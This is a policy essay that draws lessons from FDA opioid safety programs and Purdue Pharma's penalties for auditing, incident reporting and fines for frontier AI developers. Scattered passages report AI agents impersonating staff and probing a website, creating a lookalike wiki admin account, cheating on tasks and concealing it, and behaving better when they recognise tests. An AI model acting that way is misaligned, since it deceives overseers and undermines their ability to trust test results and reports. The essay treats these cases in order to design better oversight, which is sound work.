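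Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept that lawmakers can't wait for observed harm in such cases. They want policy to also draw on simulations, tests in which experts attack a model, and the history of other industries. The opioid programs help little with that kind of evidence. Their lessons about surveys, comparison groups and missing records apply much better to common harms such as scams or bad medical advice.

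### What restriction costs

When the fentanyl program began, prescriptions fell by 26.9 percent among Medicare patients with cancer and by 27.0 percent among those without. The program therefore seems to have reduced prescribing about equally in both groups, although the drugs are meant only for patients with cancer. Cancer patients received 28 percent of the prescriptions in the study, so they would account for roughly 28 percent of the prescriptions that the program prevented.

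Fleischman and colleagues call this a potential unintended consequence. Their data do not show how those patients fared. Some may have switched to another painkiller, and others may have been safer without the drug because they were not opioid-tolerant. Under a broader definition of cancer, the cut affected patients without cancer somewhat more. But a dying patient may be left in pain because a doctor can't be bothered to fill in a form, and the program's main reports would not have recorded it.

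Patients already taking opioids faced a different danger if their doctors stopped the drugs suddenly. In April 2019 the FDA warned doctors not to do this to people who were physically dependent on opioids, after reports of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Neither safety program included instructions to stop the drugs suddenly. But doctors were under pressure from many sources to prescribe less, and frightened doctors could protect themselves by cutting patients off.

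People also found substitutes for prescription opioids. Opioid prescribing fell by 34 percent between 2012 and 2018, but overdose deaths reached a record in 2017, largely because of heroin and illegal fentanyl. According to the Inspector General's report, patients who had become addicted turned to those drugs as prescribing decreased. The fall in prescribing did not cause all of these deaths, since illegal fentanyl was also becoming much more common. But a regulator that looked only at prescriptions would have seen steady improvement.

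Established companies can also use safety rules against competitors. According to AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl*, makers of generic drugs complained that brand-name companies were using REMS programs to delay them. In 2016, 37 states sued the maker of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, alleging that it had not taken part in a legally required shared program.

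Each of these harms has a parallel in AI. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) describes how Fable 5 came back after its suspension with safeguards that hand requests to a weaker model more often. Such safeguards can easily restrict legitimate users, because an engineer repairing a security flaw may ask much the same question as a criminal trying to exploit it. Someone blocked by one developer can turn to a downloaded model that nobody monitors, and the most determined criminals are probably the most likely to do so.

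Privacy is also at stake. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. People might then have to show identification before using a chatbot, even for routine tasks such as making a spreadsheet. Broader monitoring duties could also mean that more strangers read private conversations about illness or debt.

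How much paperwork a small firm faces depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold. California's revenue threshold spares start-ups some of it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

Limits on who could get a drug caused most of the harm to patients, and reporting duties caused much less. If a developer sends a regulator a monthly count of scams, no user loses access, although someone has to pay for the count and protect the data behind it. There is therefore a fairly good case that stronger reporting duties would do more good than harm. It is much less certain that a power to keep a model off the market would.

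### The argument over an FDA for AI

That power is what people usually mean by an "FDA for AI". AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes Anderljung and colleagues, who describe requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, as a more preventive approach. They note that governments already require licences in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said that frontier models should be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

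*Certified Safe* sets out steps for approving very large AI models, based mostly on how the government certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training such a model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its release and for safety measures afterwards. The proposal lists designing reliable experiments as one of the main difficulties. The FDA had the same trouble with long-acting opioids, when it set a goal that nobody could measure.

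Sexton also wants compulsory checks before release. Developers currently submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body whose $15 million budget he considers far too small. He acknowledges that agencies can be slow and that a president could use the power to punish a company for political reasons. Private auditors might be quicker, but the developers would pay them, so they could end up approving models without proper scrutiny.

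AI developers disagree about how much power outside bodies should have over releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts a proposal from OpenAI, under which the evaluator could not block a release, with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared blocking a release to grounding unsafe aeroplanes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). Two days after that article, the government blocked Anthropic's models, but without the independent audits Amodei had asked for.

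Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects an FDA for AI. He expects it to favour established companies, punish those the government dislikes and leave everyone unsure of the law. But he thinks the White House's current approach may be worse. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, within limits set by Congress, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a danger the government never publicly explained. He wants Congress to pass a law with clear standards that covers only significant risks. Sexton would go much further, but he makes nearly the same complaint about the Fable 5 order.

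Carpenter's position lies between theirs. He considers approval a poor fit for frontier AI if lawmakers apply it simplistically, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed formula and dose, but a model might count as a new product each time the developer retrains it or someone connects it to a new tool.

The opioid record supports the case for an FDA for AI less than its supporters might hope, because the FDA had approved OxyContin, its label and every drug in the fentanyl program. Licensing AI models could prevent some dangerous releases, but a regulator would still need to find out what happened afterwards. Opponents of licensing face the same problem sooner and would have to rely more on evidence collected after release, because models would not be checked beforehand.

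## Monitoring and reporting that does not rest on the developer's word

A frontier model, licensed or not, can cause harm that nobody foresaw before its release. A regulator that gets all its evidence from the developer is in much the same position as the FDA was with the opioid makers. The regulator can do better by deciding in advance what the developer must measure and by collecting some evidence from other people. A determined developer could probably evade any one of these arrangements, but evading several at once would be harder.

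### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

The safety program for long-acting opioids ran for five years without showing whether it had saved any lives, because nobody had set up a way to measure this. An AI regulator could require, before release, an evaluation plan that names the outcomes to measure, records a baseline and sets the threshold at which the developer has to act.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose something similar for AI that makes medical predictions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The monitoring team would compare the model's accuracy before release (M0) with its accuracy afterwards (M1), and test whether the drop, M0 − M1, exceeds a tolerable limit chosen in advance (τ) by more than chance would explain.

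Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 percent of 1,000 medical questions before release, and the plan allows a drop of two points. Later, doctors check 1,000 of its answers to real patients and find that 91 percent are correct. If the true drop were only two points, a drop of four or more would appear in about 4 percent of such samples. A plan with the usual 5 percent cut-off would therefore require the developer to fix the model or stop offering it for medical use. Without a plan, the developer could call 91 percent an excellent score.

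Such plans are rare even in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Their proposal does not cover language models, which would be harder to monitor this way. Someone has to work out the right answer to every sampled question, and a good average can hide a steep decline for one group of patients. The public also has not used the model before release, so there is no baseline for public misuse. The regulator could instead compare against the developer's previous model, or against accounts still waiting for a new safeguard.

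A developer could defeat the plan by proposing measures it already expects to pass, or by replacing the model before the first check is due and arguing that the plan no longer applies. The regulator would therefore have to approve the measures and apply them to the next model too. It should also be wary of changes to the measures partway through, since the fentanyl makers' survey results improved because a question was changed.

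### A random sample of conversations

The fentanyl makers' group went years without finding any improper prescribing, though finding some would have taken little work. If 51 percent of patients were not opioid-tolerant, the chance that ten randomly chosen patients would all be tolerant is 0.49^10, or about 0.08 percent. Ten records could not have given the FDA a precise figure, and some patients who looked non-tolerant would have turned out to have proper prescriptions. But checking those records would have made it hard for the group to keep reporting that it had found nothing.

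An outside auditor should draw the sample at random from the full set of records, because a company that chooses the records for an inspector can choose only good ones.

For a frontier model, the records are users' conversations and the logs of what agents did. The rate of serious misuse will be much lower than 51 percent. If one conversation in 10,000 helps a scammer, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, so software would have to do most of the reading.

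The auditor could also save time by starting with the conversations that the developer's own filter has flagged, as long as it samples the others too. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations in a month and the filter flags 5,000. The auditor checks 500 of the flagged conversations and finds 400 real scams, which suggests about 4,000 in all 5,000. It then searches 50,000 unflagged conversations and finds five scams, which suggests that the filter missed about 1,000. On these estimates, the filter catches roughly 80 percent of scams. But the second estimate is based on only five cases, so the number missed could be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300, and the auditor might want a larger sample before criticising the developer.

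People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so privacy is a serious objection to this monitoring. Stein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the problem. Users can donate their conversations, or analysts can work with anonymised data and methods that protect privacy. Donation respects users' wishes but has the same weakness as the opioid surveys, because scammers are unlikely to volunteer their conversations.

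The second approach is better for detecting abuse. The auditor could run its software on the developer's servers and take away only the totals, much as the FDA sends queries to insurers through Sentinel. A few trained reviewers would still have to read some conversations to check the software's judgements. Removing names would not protect everyone, since a user who mentions a rare disease and a small village is easy to identify. The auditor should therefore let reviewers read only a small number of conversations, and should record who opened each one.

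A developer could defeat the audit by keeping bad conversations out of the records. It could sell businesses a service that stores no logs, and its riskiest customers might switch to that service. It could also delete records before the auditor arrives.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 economics study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, mentions a theoretical proposal in which whoever pays for monitoring randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. To detect deleted records, an AI auditor could similarly open ordinary accounts, make 50 requests that break the developer's rules and later look for them in the records. If only 40 appear, the records are incomplete. The auditor could also check whether the filter had flagged the requests.

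### Who picks and pays the auditor

An audit is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report bad news. An experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on how to prevent this.

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly environmental audit from an outside firm that they chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking the pollution readings usually cost more than plants paid for an audit, so at least some auditors probably skipped some of them.

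The researchers worked with the state regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half kept the old system. The other half, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor's pay came from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
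3. A separate technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of a second check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that did not choose and pay them, so it is hard to blame the earlier results on a few dishonest firms. The plants also polluted less, and the largest reductions came from the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an accurate report.

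Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A central pool with no second checks might have achieved much less. Some weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. The agency could take a second reading at the same chimney and compare the two numbers, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors for accuracy suits the parts of an AI audit that someone can repeat, such as counting scams in a fixed sample or rerunning a set of attacks. A second opinion is still useful for the rest, but docking an auditor's pay for every disagreement would be unfair.

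### The auditors in the White House Accord

Under the White House Accord, each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safeguards and then assess them. It could also agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

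Desai runs Schellman, which sells these audits and might benefit from stricter rules about who can do them. But her warning fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors had plenty of formal qualifications. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that credible standards also keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. In Gujarat, an honest auditor who took every reading would have struggled to compete at the prices plants were paying.

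The six companies could adopt most of the Gujarat system without a new law. They would pay into a common fund, from which auditors would receive a fixed fee, and an independent body would assign the auditors at random from an approved list. A second firm would repeat a fifth of the tests, chosen at random. The auditor's report would go to someone outside the company as well as to the board committee.

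A White House task force could set this up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members met with the companies to agree on the Accord's deadlines, according to Stan. But the task force should probably not choose the auditors itself. After the government's order against Anthropic in June, a developer might reasonably worry that officials would use a hostile auditor to punish it.

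There may also be too few suitable firms. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while professional auditors understand internal controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified for everything. Mixed teams could help, but a list of three or four firms would offer little choice for random assignment.

Even if a developer does not choose its auditor, it could still influence the auditor by offering lucrative consulting work later, so the rules should ban such contracts for several years after the audit. The developer could also withhold records and cite security as the reason. The auditor can't always get those records, but it should be free to state in its report what it requested and did not receive.

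### Reports that go around the developer

Several pharmacists told Purdue about dangerous doctors, and in thousands of cases the information went no further than Purdue. An independent reporting channel would let people who notice harm from an AI model tell a public body directly. Stein and colleagues suggest an ombudsman for the public, and Illinois plans to accept reports from the public under its new law.

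Businesses and researchers would need slightly different arrangements. A company that builds on a model can supply logs and identify the exact version it was using. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour may have to break the developer's terms of use, and so needs assurance that the developer will not close the account or sue.

Outsiders have already published their own reports, as Hugging Face did after the July attack. In three events in October 2026, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They did not reach any private data. The events involved another company, Trajectory Labs, and took place during an outside evaluation of a model's alignment. A reporting rule that covered only developers could easily have missed them, so outside testers need reporting duties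 too.

Victims may not know that a model was involved. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents created an account on the German wiki that looked like the administrator's, with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. An administrator who noticed the account would probably have suspected a person. The reporting form should therefore accept incidents whose cause is unknown, and someone at the public body has to investigate them.

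A developer could keep reports out of the channel by settling complaints privately in return for silence, or by putting a confidentiality clause in its contracts with business customers. Lawmakers could make such clauses unenforceable where they would prevent reports to a regulator.

### Estimating how much nobody reported

A second channel also helps a regulator estimate how many incidents are missing from both lists. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

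Suppose a developer reports 120 incidents in a year, an independent channel collects 80, and 16 appear in both lists. The developer therefore reported 16 of the 80 incidents that the independent channel knew about, or a fifth. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total is five times 120:

120 × 80 / 16 = 600

The two lists together contain 184 different incidents, so about 416 more would have reached neither.

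This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. That is often false. Dramatic incidents will probably appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

The error can be very large. Suppose there are 100 dramatic incidents and 3,500 subtle ones. The developer reports 50 of the dramatic incidents and 70 of the subtle ones, while the independent channel picks up 30 dramatic and 50 subtle ones. If the two work independently within each group, they should share about 15 dramatic incidents and one subtle one. The lists again contain 120 and 80 incidents, with 16 in common, so the estimate is still 600. But the true total is 3,600, and the developer reported only a thirtieth of it. Estimating each type of incident separately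 would reduce the error, if the regulator has enough cases.

The bias can also go the other way. People who complain to the developer may feel they have done their part and not contact the regulator. The overlap would then be too small, and the estimate would make the developer look worse than it is. The overlap would also be too small if clerks failed to notice that two reports describe the same incident. Missing four of the 16 matches would raise the estimate to 800. With so few matches, chance alone could easily move the estimate by a couple of hundred.

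So 600 should not be the basis for a fine. It would be a good reason to examine the developer's records.

A developer does not improve its estimated share by padding its report with trivial events, because the share depends only on how many of the independent channel's 80 incidents it reported. But it could inflate the share by watching the other channel and copying its incidents. If it added 40 of those incidents to its own list, it would seem to have reported 56 of the 80, or 70 percent. The regulator should therefore collect the developer's list before anyone at the company can see the other one.

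### Results for each model

An AI regulator could repeat the FDA's mistake with the pooled fentanyl reports by accepting one figure for an industry or even for one developer.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The company's researchers write their own tests, run new models through them and publish the results for each model, which show how much an average can hide. The tracker has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models.

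One set of 25 scenarios in 11 environments measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The three Google models average about 30 percent, which describes none of them well, so a business that uses Google's models needs to know which one it has.

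Results like these are valuable because Google did not have to agree to publish them. But the tracker measures behaviour on set tasks, not how people use the models or what harm follows. Suppose a popular model cheats on 0.8 percent of 10 million tasks, and an obscure one on 62.8 percent of 10,000. The popular model would cheat 80,000 times and the obscure one about 6,300 times. A regulator would need the developers' usage figures to calculate these totals.

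The tracker also can't measure how a model behaves inside another company's product, with different instructions and tools. It reports on model releases, so it would not have detected the agents that attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Each result applies only to the version Gray Swan tested, which the developer may have changed since.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. A developer could still train a model to do well on similar scenarios without improving its behavior elsewhere, or give testers a version that behaves better than the one it sells. Testers can guard against being given a different version by buying access under another name.

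The testers' independence also matters. On 2 December, Gray Swan added a credit for Meta to its cheating test. A developer may have useful expertise, but readers should be able to find out what it contributed to a test that ranks its competitors.

### When a model recognises a test

Even when the questions are private, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The company in the scenario may have an invented name, the files may be unusually tidy, or the opportunity to cheat may be too convenient. Models are also trained on text that includes descriptions of safety tests. If training has rewarded good behaviour in situations like these, a model may behave well in them and worse elsewhere, even if nobody at the developer planned it.

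Suppose an agent cheats on 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Outside testers will measure a cheating rate of 1 percent. The next version cheats on 20 percent of real tasks but recognises 19 tests out of 20. The testers will again measure 1 percent, although the rate of cheating on real tasks has doubled.

Asking a model about its own behavior is not a reliable way to monitor it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that all five models it examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

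Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by rebuilding them from real tasks with the users' details removed. More importantly, they can compare test results with a random sample of real use. If agents cheat in 1 percent of tests and 10 percent of sampled tasks, either the tests are unrepresentative or the model is recognising them. Similarly, the Gujarat inspectors did not announce their visits, because a plant manager who knows the date can clean up for the day.

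Monitoring real use can't replace tests for rare and severe dangers such as biological weapons. But regulators should place less weight on a good test result if the model shows signs of detecting that it is being tested.

### What the developer's own staff find

A developer's abuse team may hold the best evidence about a model. Purdue had such a team. When one of its reviewers recommended reporting Prescriber-2 to the DEA, colleagues reversed the recommendation within hours, and the DEA had no way of knowing about it.

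A regulator could require the developer to report its abuse team's serious findings. The time limit for reporting would start when a trained reviewer concludes that a case meets a written standard, such as a specific and credible threat to someone's life. A manager could add a note of disagreement but could not stop the report. The standard would have to be high to limit false alarms.

The same duty should cover what staff learn about the developer's own agents. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover of the German wiki many months before it became public. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission at some point, so its public silence does not prove that regulators were unaware. If the duty had existed, the regulator would have had the dates on which OpenAI's staff first identified the problem and reported it.

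A developer could avoid this duty by keeping its staff from reaching a conclusion. It could keep the team small, or encourage reviewers to discuss awkward cases by phone. Something similar happened at Purdue, where a supervisor advised an employee not to write up the patients with withdrawal symptoms. Random audits give the regulator something to compare with the team's findings. If an auditor finds 40 serious threats in a sample and the abuse team has recorded only two of them, the team is either overwhelmed or not searching thoroughly.

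### Publication without a request

Rollman and colleagues waited more than five years for the first large release of the fentanyl program's records. Doctors and patients could have used that information years earlier. If publication were automatic, a regulator would release the developer's reports and its own replies on fixed dates, unless it gave a written reason for withholding something. This would also put some pressure on the regulator, because everyone could see how long it took to reply.

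*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House decided in August 2026 not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI.

Some secrecy is justified. Stein and colleagues warn that details of incidents can help criminals and that usage figures can show competitors which markets are profitable. They also warn that commercial interests and public safety can conflict where governments have promised full confidentiality. A regulator could withhold the details of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it and still publish the model's name, the type of harm, and the dates of discovery and reporting. Outsiders could use those two dates alone to check whether OpenAI met the EU deadline for the wiki.

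Usage figures should be on the same timetable. Stein and colleagues list some that governments could start requesting, including total use, its breakdown by industry and region, what people use the model for, and how often applications give it tools such as a web browser. They point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which already receives totals from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. The regulator could publish broad categories so that no customer can be identified.

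A developer could prevent publication by marking every page as a trade secret. The law could require the developer to justify each redaction and let the regulator overrule it. A developer that discloses everything in vague language is harder to deal with, which is one reason to ask for numbers and dates instead of long descriptions.

### Employees who go to the regulator

Regulators and auditors have to know which records to ask for, and employees often know which ones would embarrass the company. At Purdue, sales representatives and a staff doctor raised concerns with an employer that had a strong financial interest in continuing as before.

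A protected channel would let an AI developer's employees take the same information directly to a regulator. The regulator would keep their names confidential, and the law would forbid the developer from firing or suing them. California's SB 53 already protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

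That leaves out many people who could have useful information, such as contractors who review conversations. It may also leave out the kind of failure that was most common in the opioid programs. For example, an engineer who knows that her company counts scams by searching for the word "scam" has seen neither a violation nor a catastrophe. Protection should also cover people who reasonably believe that information sent to a regulator is misleading, even if it is technically accurate.

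Some reports will be mistaken, and a few will come from people with a grudge, so the regulator should treat every report as a reason to look at particular records, not as proof. This also protects the employee who reported, because the regulator can request the records in what looks like a routine audit.

A developer could make whistleblower protections ineffective without violating them. If only four people can open a file, the developer knows that any leak from it came from one of them. Employees with valuable company shares may also decide that an honest report would cost them too much, even if the developer isn't allowed to fire them for it.

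## Penalties and powers that make reporting worthwhile

Independent audits and protected employees make it more likely that someone will discover what a developer has hidden. But discovery deters the developer only if it leads to serious consequences. The FDA had two ways to impose such consequences on opioid manufacturers and used neither.

### The sanctions the FDA left unused

If a manufacturer violates its REMS, the FDA can deem the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship across state lines. The agency can also impose a civil penalty. The rules that follow *Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code cap the penalty at $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. A manufacturer that continues the violation after written notice owes $250,000 for the first 30 days. The amount then doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period, up to a total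 of $10 million.

Inflation adjustments have raised these caps by about half. *Penalty adjustment and table*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists $377,701 per violation, $1,510,803 per proceeding and $15,108,023 for violations that continue after notice. A manufacturer that ignored the notice would reach the $15,108,023 limit after about 11 months, and further delay would not increase its penalty in that proceeding.

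The misbranding power is severe but hard to use. If the fentanyl manufacturers had filed a survey six months late, the FDA could have stopped shipments, but cancer patients would have lost their pain relief. Eight manufacturers shared that program, so punishing a joint failure this way could have removed every drug of its kind at once. The manufacturers could reasonably assume that the FDA would never do this.

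A fine doesn't limit patients' access to a drug, but before imposing one, the FDA must give written notice and offer a formal hearing, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. This process is a lot of work for a maximum fine of about $1.5 million. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The agency is not receiving timely reports from industry sponsors*, which covered a 2013 Inspector General report, the FDA had not yet fined any company or withdrawn any drug over a REMS.

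In 2020 the HHS Office of Inspector General called the existing sanctions impractical for simple violations and asked the FDA to seek a simpler power to impose fines. Its example was a manufacturer's failure to make a good-faith effort to hand over data it could easily provide. A quick fine might have helped when the fentanyl manufacturers took 16 months to supply answers to one survey question.

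Simpler fines would not have been enough, though, because the FDA never determined that a manufacturer had violated either opioid program. The agency also needed a firmer rule to enforce. Each REMS has an assessment plan that lists what the manufacturer should measure, and in 2013 the Inspector General recommended that the FDA ask Congress to make these plans enforceable. The FDA neither agreed nor disagreed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*.

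The FDA responded to the 2020 recommendation by promising a working group, which would draft a proposal for Congress if it found a feasible approach. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists the recommendation as implemented and closed on 31 March 2025, the same day it closed the recommendation about assessment plans. The office does not explain on its web page what the FDA did.

There is little sign that FDA has gained a simpler power to impose REMS fines. FDA's *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals* includes no request for one. A year earlier, FDA's *FY 2025 Legislative Proposals* included a request for the power to require safety programs for animal drugs. FDA may have requested simpler fines in another year, and a recommendation to "seek" authority can count as implemented even if Congress refuses. But the current penalty table has the same structure as the old one, with larger amounts.

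### What Purdue paid, and when

Prosecutors had much stronger sanctions than the FDA. In the 2007 case, Purdue's affiliate agreed to pay about $600 million and three executives agreed to pay $34.5 million. The company's share was less than three months of the OxyContin sales that Purdue forecast in 2011. The judge sentenced the executives to probation and community service.

Purdue's second guilty plea, in 2020, brought much larger financial penalties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations* called the criminal penalties the largest ever for a drug manufacturer.

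| Part of the bill | Amount | What the federal government agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $3.544 billion | Collect no separate cash payment |
| Criminal forfeiture | $2 billion | Take $225 million, and credit up to $1.775 billion for what state and local governments receive |
| Civil settlement | $2.8 billion | Hold an unsecured claim in Purdue's bankruptcy |

The government accepted $225 million from Purdue Pharma to settle a bill of more than $8.3 billion, less than 3% of the total (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, separately agreed to pay the government another $225 million to settle civil claims.

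The government had a good reason to collect so little, because Purdue was bankrupt and each dollar for the US Treasury would have been a dollar less for states, cities and victims. The bankruptcy plan gives these and other creditors about $7.4 billion in cash, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's lawyers, Davis Polk. Up to $865 million of this goes to individual victims, who are expected to get $8,000 to $16,000 each, according to Mulvihill. Some may get nothing because they can't find prescription records from more than 20 years ago.

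Most of the $7.4 billion comes from the Sacklers, who are to pay up to $7 billion over 15 years, including $1.5 billion at the start. The family received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018 and said that nearly half went on taxes for the business. If they pay the remaining $5.5 billion in equal yearly amounts, the full $7 billion is worth about $5.3 billion today, discounted at 5 percent a year. That is close to what the family kept after tax, before counting any investment returns. The family also lost the company, but on these figures the settlement roughly takes back the money from those years and adds little as punishment.

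Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma’s $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026) reports that she called the deal the best choice she had and wished she had the power to do more. On 1 May a new company, Knoa Pharma, took over nearly all of Purdue's business. A nonprofit foundation owns Knoa, which does not have to maximise profits, and the Sacklers have no stake or role in it. Knoa still sells opioids, but a court injunction restricts how it operates and an independent monitor checks that it complies.

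Prosecutors charged only the company in the second case, although the 2020 agreement did not protect any individual from criminal charges. Arleo, who had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". By contrast, the founder of the fentanyl maker Insys received five and a half years in prison. Prosecutors in that case could show a jury that particular executives had run a bribery scheme.

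The delay also weakened the penalty, because anyone at Purdue who approved a sales visit in 2008 had plenty of time to collect a bonus and retire before the company was sentenced. Purdue admitted to conduct that began in May 2007 and lasted until at least March 2017. It was sentenced 19 years after that conduct began and nine years after it ended. More than five of those years passed between the guilty plea and the sentence, while courts considered whether the bankruptcy plan could shield the Sacklers from lawsuits. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024, and under the revised plan creditors can keep their right to sue if they accept a smaller payment.

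### When silence pays

A company that thinks only about money will stay silent if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains by saying nothing, p is the chance that someone finds out, and F is the penalty if they do. If silence is worth $10 million and the company has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $50 million.

Flagged prescribers brought Purdue more than $100 million a year. The REMS penalty for violations that continue after notice is capped at $15.1 million, so even a company certain to be caught would lose about 55 days of that revenue. This comparison is an illustration, since Purdue's conduct fell under criminal law and was not a REMS violation. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a company from failing to report for a year.

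Revenue overstates the gain, because the tablets cost money to make and some of the patients would have needed the drug anyway. But if honest reporting had cost Purdue only a fifth of that revenue, staying silent would still have been worth $20 million a year to the company, more than the cap.

The criminal penalties were nominally large enough to make reporting worthwhile. The flagged doctors' OxyContin prescriptions from 2007 to 2018 were worth about $1.17 billion, and the fine and forfeiture came to $5.544 billion. A company facing those penalties would gain from keeping quiet only if the chance of being caught was below about 21 percent. But delay weakened the deterrent. At the same discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar of penalty due in 2026 was worth about 40 cents in 2007. If the gains are discounted in the same way, the break-even chance rises to about 40 percent.

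This assumes that the company will pay the penalty. By the time prosecutors charged Purdue, the company was bankrupt and its owners had taken billions of dollars out of it. The condition also differs for the people who make the decisions. A sales manager who keeps a suspicious doctor on the list may earn a bonus this year, while the penalty falls on the company much later.

Exposure also brings lawsuits and lost customers, so F is larger than the official fine. An AI developer about to sell shares to the public has a lot to lose if investors learn that it hid an incident. These costs can make a low fine more effective than it looks, but they depend on how embarrassing the story is. A missing report about an obscure security failure might interest only the regulator.

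### Maximum fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to large developers that fail to report an incident, make false statements about catastrophic risk or break their own published safety framework. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the law sets no fine for those that don't. Penalising a developer for breaking its own framework makes its promises binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

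New York's RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 was also weakened after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing access to a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duty to report incidents.

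Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $128,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needed to earn it |
|---|---|
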